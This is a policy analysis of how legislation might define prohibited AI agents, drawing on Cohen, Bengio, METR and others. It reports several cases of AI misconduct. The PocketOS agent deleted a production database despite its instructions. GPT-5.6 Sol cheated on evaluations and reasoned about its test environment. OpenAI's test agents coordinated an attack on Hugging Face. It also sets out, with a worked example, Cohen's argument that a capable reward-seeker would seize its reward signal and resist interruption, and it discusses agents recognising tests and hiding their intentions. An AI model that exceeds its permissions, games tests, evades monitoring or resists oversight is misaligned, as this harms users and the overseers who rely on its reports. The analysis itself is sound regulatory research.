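Lists also leave out actions they should cover. According to the PocketOS agent's later explanation, its instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user requested them. The agent instead deleted the database through Railway's programming interface. A broader ban on "destructive actions" would have covered the deletion, but a court would then have to decide which deletions are destructive.

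### Approval before irreversible acts

Another behavioural definition would prohibit any system that takes irreversible actions without a person's approval. It would have covered the PocketOS agent, however short its sequence of actions was. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives a reason to focus on irreversible actions, arguing that errors do less lasting harm when they can be undone. A drafter could start with the examples in *Delegation Rights* (2026), which include irreversible money transfers, changes to security settings, legally binding submissions and the deletion of important data.

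Reversibility is hard to determine. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully undoing an action. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes that the company eventually recovered the PocketOS database. PocketOS could not have restored it alone, so the deletion fails the second condition, although a defendant would surely point out that the data was recovered. Railway's dashboard already allowed customers to undo such a deletion for 48 hours, but its programming interface did not. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the interface, which made the same command reversible without any change to the agent.

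Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 software tools into five classes of reversibility, from R0 to R4. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, 75 of 148 ratings matched the original class and 67 were higher. This suggests that the classes leave a lot of room for argument, although the review was not an independent test. Waghmare and Sufi also replayed recorded runs to see when their approval rule would have interrupted an agent. It would have interrupted the agent before the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one. It would also have interrupted 1,209 harmless runs a total of 1,904 times, or before about one call in five.

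At that rate, the scheduled assistant would need some 940 approvals on a day when it ran all 4,320 commands. According to notes by jc-aiwiki on Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of tool calls through the company's public interface were irreversible. If the definition covered only irreversible actions, the assistant would need about 35 approvals that day. The figures come from different kinds of work, and Waghmare and Sufi's rule also covers actions whose effects people can only partly repair. Still, a person might read 35 requests a day carefully, but almost certainly not 940.

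Even a workable approval rule would be an odd way to define a prohibited agent. It would cover a simple program that sends customers automatic e-mails, because an e-mail can't be undone once it is read, but it would miss an agent that spent months on reversible steps, such as renting computers and opening accounts, until it was hard to stop. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for military agents, deals with part of this problem by adding up small irreversible effects. Each action gets a score from 0 for fully reversible to 1 for fully irreversible, and the agent must stop for human authorisation when the total reaches a set budget. If every action scored 1 and the budget were 50, this would be Osogami's limit. With realistic scores, 10,000 ledger lookups would add nothing to the total, while one weapons release could use up the budget. But the regulator would have to check the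 scores, and the months of reversible steps would still add nothing.

### Conduct and a ban on building

A purely behavioural test applies only after an agent has acted. An agent that has never run cannot have exceeded a limit on length, taken a listed action or skipped an approval. For serious risks, Russell and his co-authors also want requirements before release, such as certification based on a structured safety argument. Osogami's submissions to a regulator have the same purpose.

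But showing in advance that a system won't do something requires evidence about its design or abilities. This changes a limit of 50 actions only modestly, because a developer can put a counter in the scaffold and an inspector can check it. The counter restrains only that deployed system, though, and anyone who obtains the model can write a scaffold without one. Showing that a system will never copy itself is much harder than showing that it will stop after 50 actions.

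Cohen and co-authors want to stop developers from building dangerous long-term planning agents, and a limit on behaviour can't do that. Under Osogami's limit, a company could train and store a system able to plan years ahead, as long as the system stopped after 50 actions each time it ran. Legislatures do sometimes punish preparation, such as possessing burglars' tools, but the statute then has to describe the tools. A limit on behaviour fits better as a condition of a licence to operate an agent. A regulator could withdraw the licence if it found a breach in the logs.

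## Can a prohibited agent be defined by how it is built?

A law that bans building an agent has to describe something an inspector can find before the agent runs, such as how it was trained or the parts of its software. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposed banning developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and placing strict controls on the resources needed to build them.

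Jakub Kraus read out the paper's definition when he interviewed Cohen for the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group. It covers any algorithm designed to produce plans and choose between them based on its estimate of how well each would serve a given goal over a long period. A court could look for evidence of that design in the training code. But the definition sets no minimum length for a long period, and software that compares ten-year investment plans for a power company seems to meet it. The ban therefore relies heavily on the words "sufficiently capable" to exclude such software.

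### Why a reward-seeker might remove its overseers

The paper's main concern is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more. Cohen's argument starts from the fact that the reward reaches the agent through a physical process, such as a person typing a score. A very capable agent can't rule out that interfering with this process would bring a high reward, so it has reason to try if doing so would sacrifice little reward. Once it controlled the signal, its main remaining incentive would be to prevent interruptions. Because the chance of an interruption never falls to zero, more resources would always help the agent reduce it.

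Suppose an agent earns one point each day its operators approve its work, which they do on 90% of days. Seizing the signal would take 30 days without any points and then bring a point every day. An agent that counts only the next 20 days expects 18 points from honest work and none from a takeover. For an agent that counts the next 1,000 days, honest work brings 900 points and a successful takeover brings 970. If a failed takeover brings nothing, attempting one is the better choice once its chance of success exceeds about 93%. A weak agent would rarely have such a chance, which is why the proposal covers only capable agents.

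The argument depends on several assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, act rationally under uncertainty and be able to experiment with its own inputs without giving up too much. A takeover must also be possible. The most disputable assumption is that the agent will be open to the idea that controlling its reward signal is as good as doing the work. Cohen admits that this is much less plausible for people, many of whom would refuse a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, and he can't say what makes people different. If human development can produce someone who refuses, training might produce a network that does too. He thinks this unlikely for very capable reinforcement learners, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises the score.

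Cohen does not claim that every long-term planning agent would be dangerous. He says that some would be "magnificent", but that nobody knows how to build them. According to *Michael Cohen*, a profile by the nonprofit AI-safety organisation LawZero, he mostly looks for designs that violate the argument's assumptions, and has had some success.

### Why tests can't clear these agents

A developer might ask for permission to build the agent and then test it. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), an announcement by Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, explains that testing whether a system would escape human control would require giving it an opportunity to escape, and it might succeed. Testers could give it a false opportunity instead, but an agent that recognised the test would behave well until its release. Cohen adds that years of successful tests on agents that were fooled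 would provide no evidence about the first agent to recognise a test.

This argument applies only to passed tests. A failed test would still be an excellent reason to stop a system. But the argument makes the definition very important, because a developer whose system falls within it has no way to show that the system is harmless.

### The proposed controls and the exemption for imitators

Cohen and colleagues propose mandatory reporting and controls on production. In the interview, Cohen suggested writing the definition into law and adding proxies for capability, such as the amount of computation used in training. Export controls and treaties could extend the rule abroad, and governments could relax it as the science improved. He accepts that the ban would stop some harmless systems, and isn't optimistic about finding a definition that covers only the dangerous ones.

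He would exempt systems that purely imitate people. Predicting what a person would write may take superhuman ability, but the imitator's text will be only about as effective as the person's own. He concedes that someone might retrain an imitator toward another objective and bring out that superhuman ability. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, see more risk in imitation itself. They argue that an imitator could surpass people by running many copies that communicate quickly, and that it could learn self-preservation from the people it imitates.

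The exemption would also cover few commercial products. Developers train chatbots on human text and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is why Cohen said in 2024 that chatbots were technically reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones". Today's agents are also trained in planning and tool use, which takes them further from imitation.

### Four features a statute could name

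A drafter who wanted something more concrete than "designed to produce plans" could name particular features of the training or the software.

| Feature | Ordinary products it would cover | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning over long episodes | AlphaGo, which learned partly from the results of whole games | An agent that pursues a goal for months with a model trained only on short tasks |
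| A stored goal | A thermostat, a satnav, a to-do list with reminders | A goal that a network acquired in training and no file records |
| Memory across sessions | A chatbot that remembers a user's diet | An agent that works for a month in one uninterrupted session |
| A loop that calls tools | A chatbot that searches the web before answering | A system that writes a complete plan for people to carry out |

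Episode length comes closest to the danger Cohen describes. An episode is the stretch of activity over which training adds up the reward, and a regulator could read its length from the training records. But a game of Go can take a couple of hundred moves, as many as the commands in a long coding task, so a limit in steps would treat AlphaGo and a coding agent alike. A limit in hours would be no better, since software can play a game in minutes. Long projects also don't require long episodes. A manager who rewards a model only for its next suggestion can still carry out a year-long plan with it, if the manager can recognise good suggestions.

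Cohen's own design for a safer agent, Boxed Myopic AI, relies on both short episodes and a sealed room. The agent works with a person in the room, and when the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. Nothing the agent does to the outside world can affect its reward, so it has no reason to influence that world. Cohen admits that such an agent would be inconvenient for businesses that need constant contact with the economy.

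A stored goal is easy to find in a language-model agent because it is usually a sentence in the prompt. But "translate this page" is as much a goal as "increase the firm's profits", so a court would have to judge the content of the goal. The more worrying goals may not be written anywhere. Bengio and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour throughout training and testing but different behaviour after release.

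Memory and tool loops are easier to verify, but they are weak evidence that an agent is dangerous. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database didn't need memory of earlier sessions to do it. A rule against tool loops would have covered that agent, but also almost everything that developers build with AutoGen.

A statute could ban only systems that combine several features. Bengio and colleagues offer theoretical support for this approach, describing three pillars of agency: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the dangers of lost control, so removing one would prevent most of those dangers. A narrow agent that drives a car might be safe enough for this reason. But a ban is easier to avoid when it requires more features. If memory were one of them, a company could sell its agent without memory and let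 each customer add a notes file.

### Would the system adapt if its actions had different effects?

Researchers have also tried to define agents mathematically, without reference to particular components. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines them roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

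Kenton and colleagues' simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, 0.30. Suppose the experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and gives the mouse time to learn this. Left becomes the better choice, so a mouse that seeks cheese will switch, while a clockwork mouse that always rolls right will not. Their algorithm repeats such experiments across a causal model to find which variables are decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve.

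Whether something is an agent under this definition depends on what counts as the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. The thermostat is therefore not an agent by itself, but the thermostat together with its design process is. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the finished network, which no longer learns, generally is not. A statute that copied this definition literally might cover a developer's training run and exempt the product.

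Large language models complicate this, because they can respond to new information without retraining. An inspector could test for this fairly easily by telling a coding agent that the usual copy command now deletes files. The agent would probably use another command. But a chatbot that switches to French after learning that its reader knows no English would pass the same test, so a definition based on it would cover almost every capable language model.

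The algorithm can also draw the boundary in the wrong place. When Kenton and colleagues tried it on a model of a person and a robot that share a goal, it assigned all their decisions to a single agent. That result would not help a regulator who needs to know which decisions the person makes.

### How well does a goal predict the behaviour?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares the best prediction based on a goal with a random guess.

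Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and moves toward it 80% of the time. A random guess gives each of the two directions a probability of one half, which has a natural logarithm of −0.69. The best goal-based prediction is that the mouse seeks the cheese but errs 20% of the time. Its average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. The score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. One that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because both behaviours are equally unlikely to be accidental.

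A legislature couldn't simply choose a threshold on this scale. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, so a system that makes 30 yes-or-no choices can score up to 20.8. The score also depends on the difficulty of the task. In an experiment on a grid of 40 squares, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four and scored software that acted optimally for each target. The score for the goal of reaching the target fell as the target grew, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. A very capable agent with an easy job could therefore score low for the goal it was given. The score stayed high when it was calculated for whichever goal best fitted the software's behavior, because the software always headed for the nearest target squares and so appeared to pursue a narrower goal.

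One of their theorems shows that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must appear at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's. An inspector can therefore find evidence of a goal without waiting a week. But a high goal-directedness score for tomorrow's state doesn't show that the system is aiming at next week, which an inspector would need to show to enforce a ban on long-term planning.

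### Could an inspector apply these definitions to a large model?

How a system is built cannot serve as a general test, at least for now. MacDermott and colleagues' method for measuring goal-directedness requires running many different patterns of behaviour in the system's environment, which is easy on a small grid and very hard on the internet. They warn that the calculation may be intractable for complicated systems. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would also be uninformative, because any fixed way of choosing outputs looks perfectly directed at producing those outputs. The score may be misleadingly low if the inspector leaves out the variable the system is pursuing. Two almost identical systems can also score very differently if one early choice takes them into different situations.

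*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It finds conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and argues that researchers who look for goals inside a network have trouble defining what would count as one. This is a serious objection to any universal measure of agency. A regulator might still find a narrower test useful, such as whether a system in a simulated office acts to keep itself running. The regulator would choose the variable in advance and treat a high score as a reason to investigate, but could not clear a system because of a low score, since a capable agent might recognise the simulation and behave differently.

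### A design meant to be permitted

A law could instead describe a kind of system that developers may build freely. Bengio and colleagues propose one such system, Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions but pursue no goals. Its world model generates theories that explain the data, and its inference machine uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The inference machine averages over all plausible theories, giving more weight to those that are simpler and fit the data better. If two theories are equally probable and only one predicts that a drug will cause harm, the system would estimate a 50% chance of harm, whereas an ordinary neural network might rely on just one of them.

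Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that only estimates probabilities from data has no such preference, though it would acquire one if its developers gave one kind of answer twice the weight. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train the system on an objective that doesn't depend on the effects of its answers, give it no persistent state in which to keep a goal, and limit its actions to computing probabilities. A forecast can still influence events, as when a predicted election result changes votes, so they would have the system answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world.

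An inspector could check much of this in the training code and the system's architecture, which is an advantage over measuring goals from behaviour. But the permitted class would be small and would exclude most current chatbots, which Bengio and colleagues consider goal-directed because of their later training. Scientist AI is also still a research plan. Researchers have so far used the underlying methods only on narrow subjects, with theories short enough for small networks to generate, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown how to scale up these methods.

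### When something acts on the answers

Bengio and colleagues concede the main objection, that a good enough predictor needs very little help to become an agent. A user could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, have other software carry out the answer, and include the result in the next question. The user and the software would then supply the goal, the memory and the actions that the designers left out.

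Bengio and colleagues propose having Scientist AI check its own use. A second copy of the model would estimate the probability that a question or answer leads to harm, and the system would withhold the answer if that probability exceeded a set limit. This might work well for a company that answers questions over the internet and keeps control of the model, but it wouldn't restrain someone who had a copy of the model and removed the check. Bengio and colleagues say technical measures can't solve the problem alone, and also call for legislation and treaties.

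Suppose a short script uses the predictor to estimate how likely a firm is to double its sales within five years under each of three plans. The predictor returns 20%, 35% and 50%, and the script carries out the third plan. The predictor has no preference among the plans and the script contains no knowledge of business, but together they choose between plans by how well each is likely to serve a goal over a long period, which is how Cohen and colleagues define a long-term planning agent. Whether the ban applied to this system would depend on whether a court read "algorithm" in the legislation to mean the model or the whole deployed system.

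## Can a prohibited agent be defined by what it is able to do?

The ban that Cohen and colleagues propose covers only "sufficiently capable" agents, and the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act also uses capability wording. A legislature could define "sufficiently capable" as scoring above a set threshold on a named test, and forbid anyone to build or run a system that does. A regulator could apply such a definition before release, without knowing how the developer trained the system or whether it has a stored goal, a memory or a tool loop.

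### Training compute as a stand-in

A test can only be run on a finished system, but Cohen and colleagues want to stop some systems before anyone builds them. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, can be estimated earlier because developers have to plan for it. It also predicts the performance of language models fairly well because, as Osogami explains, most share one architecture and differ mainly in size and training data. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 4 × 10^25 operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities". The Act imposes duties such as technical documentation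 for these models but does not ban them.

This measure is weaker now that many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, because a user can get better results from the same model by paying for more computation. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) found that the year's gains came largely without larger training runs. Over that year, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to about 25%.

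Osogami doubts that a second limit, on computation during use, would fix the problem. Researchers know less about how its effects grow, and several people can run the same agent in parallel. Stored results make it hard to say where one run ends, and an agent that keeps learning mixes training with use. Regulators can still use training compute to decide which models to test first.

### How METR measures a time horizon

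METR's time horizon is the best-known candidate for the test. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another eight, it counts as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

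The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. The curve is ln(p/(1 − p)) = β ln(h/t), where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which p = 0.8. For Claude Opus 4.6, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These figures imply that β is about 0.6, so a law that capped the 50% horizon at 24 hours would permit this model even though it could be expected to complete about 40% of 24-hour tasks.

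In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a poor measure of reliability. That is a fair objection for someone deciding whether to use an agent, but the 50% figure may be better suited to a prohibition, because an agent that succeeds at a dangerous project half the time is dangerous enough to ban.

The human times are also open to challenge. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample is very small and biased and that the tasks are unrealistic. METR accepts that its times are probably too long for someone who already knows the project, and Naam mentions estimates of up to a tenfold gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. With a tenfold gap, a 24-hour task might take someone who knows the project about two and a half hours, and a defendant would ask which of the two times the legislature meant.

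A time horizon does not measure how long an agent runs. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, and METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The measure therefore handles the invoice checker better than a limit on actions does. But the scheduled assistant could pursue one goal for a year using a model with a horizon of an hour or two, if it used notes to divide the project into small enough pieces. A time horizon would therefore be the wrong measure for a legislature worried about persistence.

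### GPT-5.6 Sol under a 24-hour limit

Suppose a statute prohibits any system with a 50% horizon above 24 hours. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. Cheating means exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task disallows. Under the statute, the model's legal status would depend on how the tester scored those attempts.

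| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Under a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Permitted |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Prohibited |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Prohibited |

METR considers none of these figures robust. A statute could adopt METR's usual method of scoring cheating as failure, but cheating on a task doesn't show that the model was unable to do it honestly. Exploiting software faults is also an ability that a legislature might well want to count. Scoring cheating as success can overstate a model's ability, because finding the answer to a long project doesn't show that the model can carry the project out. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

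METR instead considered further benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This seems a sensible way to advise a company, but in court it would turn the numerical rule back into a standard based on an expert's overall impression.

### Which scaffold, and how large a budget?

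A score measures how a model performs in a particular scaffold with a particular budget. METR tries each new model on a few practice tasks, chooses a scaffold that suits it and fixes faults that would hold it back, then limits time and tokens in the main runs. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, which in Sol's case could be enough to move it across the legal line. Lassiter and Bent say that existing evaluations fail to account for differences in scaffolding and token use. Marcus thinks that much of the recent advance in coding probably came from tools and harnesses rather than larger models. If so, testing the model with a basic scaffold would understate what customers can do with it.

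Written reasoning alone makes a large difference to what a model can do. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes when the model has to answer without reasoning in writing. METR's estimates for older models that could reason in writing run to many hours, although the comparison is rough because METR used a different task set.

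A test can include the budget in its result. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the amount of money at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that amount, the agent is better value. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, giving six AI models up to $10,000 per run. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. A legal limit based on this measure would at least make the budget explicit, but a fall in the price of computing could push an unchanged model over it.

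Well-funded users may also spend far more than a tester would. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher's daily use of coding agents in October was worth $2,400 at list prices, and that use at the 90th percentile was worth $23,000. Those sums cover many tasks, but they suggest that a regulator with a few hundred dollars per task could miss what a determined operator would achieve. The developer has little reason to help the regulator, since under a ban a better scaffold could make its product illegal. A statute could require testers to use the best scaffold available, but someone might publish a better one a week after the test.

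### What a low score proves

A high score on an honest run shows that a system can do the work, but a system that scores low may still be able to do it. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment, which is some evidence for Osogami's concern that agents may recognise tests.

This is not evidence that Sol held back. Its cheating suggests, if anything, that it was trying to score well. But once a model can tell a test from ordinary work, a regulator needs reason to believe that a score below the threshold reflects what the model can do. It helps that METR had access to Sol's raw written reasoning. METR also praised OpenAI for not training the model against that reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its intentions. A law could make this a condition for accepting a test result.

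That condition would not be enough for long. METR says it could become more concerned about a future model that showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. It believes tests before release can't rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems. A capability threshold would therefore be least reliable for the most capable systems, which are the ones a ban is meant to cover.

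### When the long tasks run out

To locate a model's limit, a tester needs tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, so METR's interval for the model's limit ran from 5 to 66 hours. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, in a set of 228. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

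The imagined 24-hour limit is well inside that unreliable range. According to a March note by METR (2026), the set contained no task longer than 30 hours. A lower limit would be easier to measure, but a two-hour limit would have prohibited GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

METR has since published a new set of evaluations, released on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the title warns that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models scored philosophical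 arguments and did worse than people.

These tasks are closer to real projects, but they make a weaker basis for a rule. A computer can check whether a program runs, but a person has to decide whether a research idea is useful. Measuring how long people take to finish the tasks also becomes expensive. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for the training contest, three people working 24 hours each would cost $10,800 per task. A government could afford that for a hundred tasks, but it would have more trouble explaining why replacing faulty tasks had made a lawful model unlawful. In January, METR removed or changed tasks with confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy opportunities to cheat, and its estimates for existing models shifted somewhat.

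### The same ability in a permitted service

The main objection to a capability limit is that, even with a perfect test, it would prohibit services the law means to permit. A model able to complete a 24-hour software project can also translate a contract, check a proof or draft one reply at a time for a clerk to approve, and the limit would prohibit the model in all these uses. A legislature might accept this if it thought that anyone with the model could soon turn it into an agent. The law would then be a ban on powerful models, which is simpler to state but much broader than a ban on agents.

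The limit would also permit harmful agents. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so the agent would have been lawful.

Performance on METR's tasks is also a doubtful guide to performance elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve its models. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, and nine minutes at Google. He says the estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A limit based on METR's tasks could therefore prohibit a system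 that does poorly at long, messy projects. It could also miss one that is mediocre at coding but very good at persuading people, a skill the tasks don't test.

### Margins and the burden of proof

With intervals this wide, the outcome can depend on who bears the burden of proof. For Sol, the intervals in the first two rows of the table both include 24 hours. A prosecutor who had to show that the model exceeded the limit would fail on either method, and so would a developer who had to show that it didn't. Criminal law normally puts the burden on the prosecutor, while licensing often puts it on the applicant. The licensing approach seems better suited to an irreversible harm, though it would keep many harmless models off the market.

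A dispute over a voluntary threshold shows how a legal definition based on capability might work in practice. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a threshold that Anthropic set for itself, the point at which its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.) If its models reached the threshold, Anthropic would have to strengthen its security and monitoring. In August 2026, the company said it did not believe they had. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and estimated that, as of October, progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

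The estimate is almost exactly at the threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. Anthropic could reply that the August statement concerned an earlier date, or that AI's share of the speed-up is less than a doubling. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. If the law put the burden of proof on the developer, withholding evidence would count against the developer.

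Regulators could also leave a safety margin by intervening at a capability level below the one they fear. METR did something similar in 2025, when it judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose certain serious risks. It later estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes and treated the model as one of those increments.

If the feared level is a time horizon of 24 hours, the legal limit would have to be much lower. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, so measurement error alone could justify a limit of 12 hours. Horizons have recently doubled about every four months, so halving the limit again, to six hours, would allow for four months of progress. That would still leave no margin for better scaffolds. The same proportional increase is also not equally difficult everywhere on the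 scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a tenfold rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A six-hour limit would narrowly permit GPT-5.2, which Metavert lists at about 5.9 hours, but would prohibit Claude Opus 4.6, which has been on sale since February 2026 and which firms use for ordinary programming. A legislature unwilling to ban such products could instead require developers whose models reach six hours to apply for a licence and show how they will restrict the deployed system.

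## Can a prohibited agent be assembled from permitted parts?

A licence can restrict the system a developer sells, but an operator can assemble an agent from products that nobody would think of banning. A planner (usually a language model), a memory store, a scheduler and a tool runner (which carries out the planner's commands) all have ordinary uses. When connected, they can pursue one goal for as long as somebody pays to run them.

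The parts may also come from different companies. If one firm supplies the plans, another stores the notes and a third runs the commands, each sees a stream of short requests, and perhaps only the customer knows that they all serve one project. A ban on selling agents doesn't obviously apply to any of these suppliers, but a ban on the parts would apply to all of them and to almost every business that uses a computer. The law therefore needs an aggregation rule, which treats separate acts or parts as one whole, and a legislature has to decide when they should be combined.

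### What should the law count?

The scheduled assistant wakes 144 times a day and issues 4,320 commands in total. It stays within a limit of 50 actions in a row if the count restarts at each waking, but exceeds the limit if the count runs across the whole day.

| Unit | The assistant's total | How an operator could reduce the total | What the unit would wrongly combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to the model | Often a single command | No need to | Nothing |
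| Session | 30 | Start a new session | Very little |
| Account | 4,320 a day | Open more accounts | Unrelated jobs on one account |
| Operator | 4,320 a day, plus everything else the firm runs | Set up more companies | All of a large firm's work |
| Goal | 4,320 a day until the project ends | Describe the work as many small goals | Very little, if the court identifies the goal correctly |

Calls and sessions are easy to count, but the assistant would stay under the limit if its actions were counted per call or per session. Counting per account would put it over the limit, but the firm could avoid this by spreading the work over 100 accounts and running about 43 commands a day on each. Counting per operator would prevent this but penalise large operators. A bank whose chatbot holds 1,000 unrelated conversations a day, with ten actions in each, would reach 10,000 actions without running anything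 that resembles a long-term agent.

Grouping sessions by goal fits the harm best, but the goal is the hardest to prove. "Keep the firm's software working" could be one goal or a thousand separate repairs, and a defendant would argue that it was separate repairs. A court could avoid some of this argument by looking at what passes between sessions. Two sessions would count as one sequence if the later one carried on from instructions the earlier one had left, and no person had set a new task in between. All 144 wakings would count as one sequence because the notes file connects them, while the bank's conversations would stay separate.

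Osogami considers stored results a problem for limits on computation. They are just as much of a problem for this test, because an agent may retrieve them with no indication that an earlier run produced them. If the test placed every agent that consulted a shared customer file in the same sequence, all of a large company's agents would soon belong to one sequence. A drafter would have to separate notes about what to do next from ordinary records, which is difficult because a single file can serve as both, such as a customer file that ends with "call back on Friday".

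The statute would also have to specify which human acts restart the count. The assistant's firm might argue that each approval of a code change starts a new sequence, although the approver may know nothing about the next day's plan. It would make more sense to restart the count only when a person has reviewed the work so far and decided it should continue.

### 1,200 agents or 700?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's experiments had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no contact with one another, but that about 1,200 of them were in contact and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

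OpenAI ran all the agents, so a count by operator gives one system, while a count by session gives tens of thousands. A count based on contact gives 1,200 agents, including some 500 that did not join the attack. A count based on a shared goal gives 700, although OpenAI had assigned the agents many different tasks. A rule based on chains of command would give yet another total. METR examined 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to one coordinating agent.

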